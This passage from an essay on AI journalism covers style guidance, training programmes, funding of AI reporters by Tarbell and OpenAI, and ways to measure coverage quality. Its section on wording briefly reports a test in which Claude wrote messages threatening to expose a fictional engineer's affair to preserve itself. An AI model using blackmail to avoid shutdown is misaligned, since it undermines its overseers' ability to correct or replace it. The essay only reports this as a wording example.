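The last line of the table shows a gap in the list, because nearly all the pitfalls are ways of making AI look more impressive than it is. A reporter could dismiss the agent as glorified autocomplete, leave out both the weekend's work and the unreleased version, and commit hardly any of them. The pitfall about false claims could arguably cover this, but Kapoor and Narayanan present it as a kind of hype. The essays of August 2025 that suggested AI had stalled would mostly have avoided the pitfalls too. The pitfalls about self-interest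 cover only companies and the researchers who built the tool, so the list would also miss an article that quoted someone's warning of extinction without mentioning who paid for their work, which is Weiss-Blatt's complaint.

Some of the advice is also out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan warned reporters against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision. That was sensible for homework software in 2019, but some programs now work unsupervised for hours, and a reporter who left that out would mislead readers. Kapoor and Narayanan also called it a mistake to describe AI as a "black box", because the phrase lets developers escape blame. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether the phrase might be fair for large language models. It probably is, because developers can't fully explain why these models behave as they do. That is part of the danger, but developers are still responsible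 for releasing the models.

### Words and pictures

In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP) added its first guidance on covering AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. Under the guidance, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, reporters should not give AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and should remember that the people who build them have biases and aims.

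The current edition, from May 2026, has a longer chapter. In a new entry, the AP describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises reporters to explain what a particular agent is for, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). The AP therefore accepts a description that Kapoor and Narayanan discouraged.

A reporter can still respect the concern behind both by describing what a program did, not what it wanted. "Claude blackmailed an engineer to save itself" becomes "In a test, Claude wrote messages threatening to reveal a fictional engineer's affair." The second version is just as alarming, and every part of it can be checked. According to *AI*, an online guide that reprints some of the AP's entries, the AP's stated reason for its rule is that these systems have no thoughts or feelings. Philosophers dispute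 that, but the rule makes sense whether or not it is true, because a reporter can see only the messages.

Better wording can't fix an article that quotes only people with a stake in the product. Garance Burke, the AP investigative reporter who wrote the original guidance, made a similar point in the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), advising colleagues "to think about basic journalistic questions".

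Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, offers newsrooms a free library of illustrations to replace the usual humanoid robots and glowing brains. One appears on *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page on the donation site Every.org. It shows a dilapidated grey building against a red background, with 0s and 1s streaming from its windows. The image avoids suggesting that software has a body, but it explains little about AI. A photograph of an AI program on a screen, or of someone the program has affected, would often be more informative.

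Changing the pictures is the easiest of these remedies to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same article with a robot, an abstract illustration or a screenshot, and then ask them what the system can do.

### Training reporters who don't specialise in AI

Training programmes try to address the problem that AI has become, in Cade Metz's words, "part of everyone's beat". The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, began its AI Spotlight series in April 2024 with about 40 journalists in Berkeley. The courses are free, and the series aimed to train 1,000 journalists in two years, according to Nieman Lab's *Pulitzer’s AI Spotlight Series will train 1,000 journalists on AI accountability reporting* (2024). The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, one of the funders, describes three courses: an introduction for reporters on any desk, a deeper one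 for AI reporters, and one for commissioning editors.

The Pulitzer Center says it has now trained more than 3,000 people, in 80 countries and seven languages. (The total includes members of civil society groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the target.) In October 2025 it also chose eight journalists, from countries including India, Peru and Zimbabwe, to teach the material locally (Pulitzer Center, *AI Spotlight coaching grantees lead grassroots training on covering AI*). That could help fill the gap in incident databases outside the English-speaking press. Attendance figures show that journalists want the training, but they don't measure whether it improves their articles.

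The centre also funds investigations directly. Lawyers from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press offered to vet stories by its first ten AI Accountability Fellows before publication, without charge. For a reporter working from a leaked document, this legal review may be more useful than a training course.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published a handbook in 2023 on AI reporting for people who teach journalism. It would take years to affect newspaper coverage, and any description it gives of current AI systems would be out of date by then.

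Training also passes on the trainer's opinions. *The hype*, a chapter of a free online guide for journalists, sensibly warns against treating AGI as inevitable. But it also teaches that the real danger of AI is "already here" and not on the horizon, when AI could be dangerous both now and in the future. It wrongly lists Sam Altman as a signatory of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

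### Specialist reporters and the donors who pay them

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellowships to address the shortage of specialist reporters. Fellows train for three months and then report for nine months at outlets such as TIME or CBS News, according to the center's *Fellowship*. Most earn between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and location. The 2025 group had 16 fellows, up from seven the year before.

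Tarbell also publishes Transformer, Hashim's specialist outlet. In October 2026, Tarbell announced a fund of at least $10 million for newsrooms. The first grants were $250,000 for an investigative team at the American public broadcaster NPR and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a new show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

Most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation closely associated with effective altruism. Formerly called Open Philanthropy, it manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of public grant records, lists about $26 million received between 2022 and 2026, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about human extinction.

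The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argued that donors who fear AI are buying frightening coverage of it. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and that fellows who wrote something positive about AI had often written negative articles too.

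The Examiner's examples include deepfakes, cheating, bigoted software, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy use of data centres. Most of these are present harms, which suggests a different tilt from the one the Examiner's argument implies. If the donors wanted reporters to write about extinction instead of discrimination, they seem to have had little success. The coverage may still have been too negative, but the Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who write about many of the same things.

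Tarbell's main safeguard is that editors at the host newsroom, not Tarbell or its donors, decide what fellows write. Transformer has stricter written rules. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders have no say in its stories, reporters disclose when they write about a funder, and staff may not own shares in companies they cover. Transformer also states its own view, that AI might soon reshape society and could pose serious risks, which readers can allow for much more easily than if it were hidden.

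These rules limit what a funder can do after choosing whom to pay, but the choice itself can tilt coverage. Newton and Roose had both argued that people underestimate AI long before Tarbell funded their show, so the grant didn't buy their opinion, but it did help them reach a larger audience. Funding for outlets that lean the other way has the same effect. The *Donors* page of Proof News, which the hype critic Julia Angwin founded, lists a "responsible technology" initiative and the search company DuckDuckGo among the outlet's supporters. Proof News, too, has a firewall between its revenue and its coverage.

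### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk. The groups considered the subpoenas too broad and a form of intimidation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Tarbell was paying the reporter of an NBC story, and one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had helped to fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, writes that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. OpenAI declined to comment. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the work "instead of addressing the factual findings".

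OpenAI was right that the disclosure belonged in the article from the start, but its complaint gave no reason to doubt the story. The institute's money, $150,000 according to Manifund's records, was a small part of Tarbell's budget, but readers couldn't judge that until NBC told them about the funding.

Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. He also credits the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, even though he describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to the company. His own employer, Semafor, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on media ethics declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

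### Money from AI companies

OpenAI has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, puts OpenAI's cash gifts to newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million, about as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. Much of OpenAI's money went through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, two non-profits that have been Tofel's consulting clients.

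In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million for Lenfest's fellowships, which place AI specialists in newsrooms. Half is cash and half is credit for its products, and no other company is contributing to this round, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

This money mostly pays newsrooms to use AI, not to report on it, so OpenAI has less influence over the choice of subjects than Tarbell does. Ben Werdmuller, a former technology director at ProPublica who hired two Lenfest fellows, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he never felt he had to abandon the newsroom's "extremely careful approach". In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 non-profits, some of them in local journalism, and promised that recipients may use any company's tools or none.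 Product credits are harder to defend, because they encourage a newsroom to depend on a company it should investigate.

Tofel trusts editors who take AI companies' money to stay independent, but worries about "the temptation not to bite the hand offering it". He wants their newsrooms to spend a matching amount on scrutinising AI companies. When they tell readers about a tool that an AI company paid for, he wants them to name the company as well as the non-profit that passed the money on.

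Any bias from Tarbell's donors would appear in published articles, which anyone can read and count, as the Examiner did. Bias from OpenAI's money may be harder to detect, because it could lead an editor not to assign an investigation.

A company can also buy an outlet. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a reported "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). That is several times the total Tarbell has raised. No firewall can make a show independent of its owner, so TBPN's interviews with AI executives are best treated as company publicity.

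### How to measure whether a remedy works

Tarbell fellows have interviewed Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluator Apollo Research. In a comment that Manifund reproduces, he wrote that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he dealt with. He is well placed to notice errors about his own work, but he saw only the articles that involved him and was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Manifund also quotes, was less sure that the field needed more money, because AI reporting was already growing.

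The Pulitzer Center could test whether a course improves journalists' work by accepting more applicants than it has places for, randomly choosing who takes the course now and who takes it six months later, and comparing the articles the two groups write in between. This would be fairer than comparing journalists' work before and after a course, because reporters who sign up for training may already be improving, and everyone who covers AI gains experience.

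Coders who didn't know which reporters had taken the course would compare each article with the paper, test or announcement behind it. They would record whether the reporter had consulted anyone without a stake in the product. They would also count overstatements and understatements of the system's abilities separately, because otherwise a course that merely taught reporters to be dismissive would look like a success.

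Suppose half of the untrained reporters' articles quote an independent source, and the course raises that to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.10^2} \approx 400$$

articles, where $p$ is the average of the two shares and $d$ is the gap between them. Articles by the same person tend to resemble one another, which pushes the number up. With five articles from each reporter and a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.2), it rises to about 710 articles, or some 140 reporters in each group.

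AI Spotlight is large enough for this, but Tarbell, with 16 fellows in a year, is too small. Researchers could instead compare each Tarbell fellow's articles with those of colleagues on the same beat in the same newsroom, and with what the fellow wrote before joining. This evidence would be weaker, because Tarbell and the newsrooms choose fellows for their ability, but it would show whether fellows pick different subjects from their colleagues, which the Examiner's review could not. To study the effect of OpenAI's money, researchers could compare newsrooms that won a Lenfest fellowship with those that narrowly missed one, counting how often each investigated OpenAI before and after the award.
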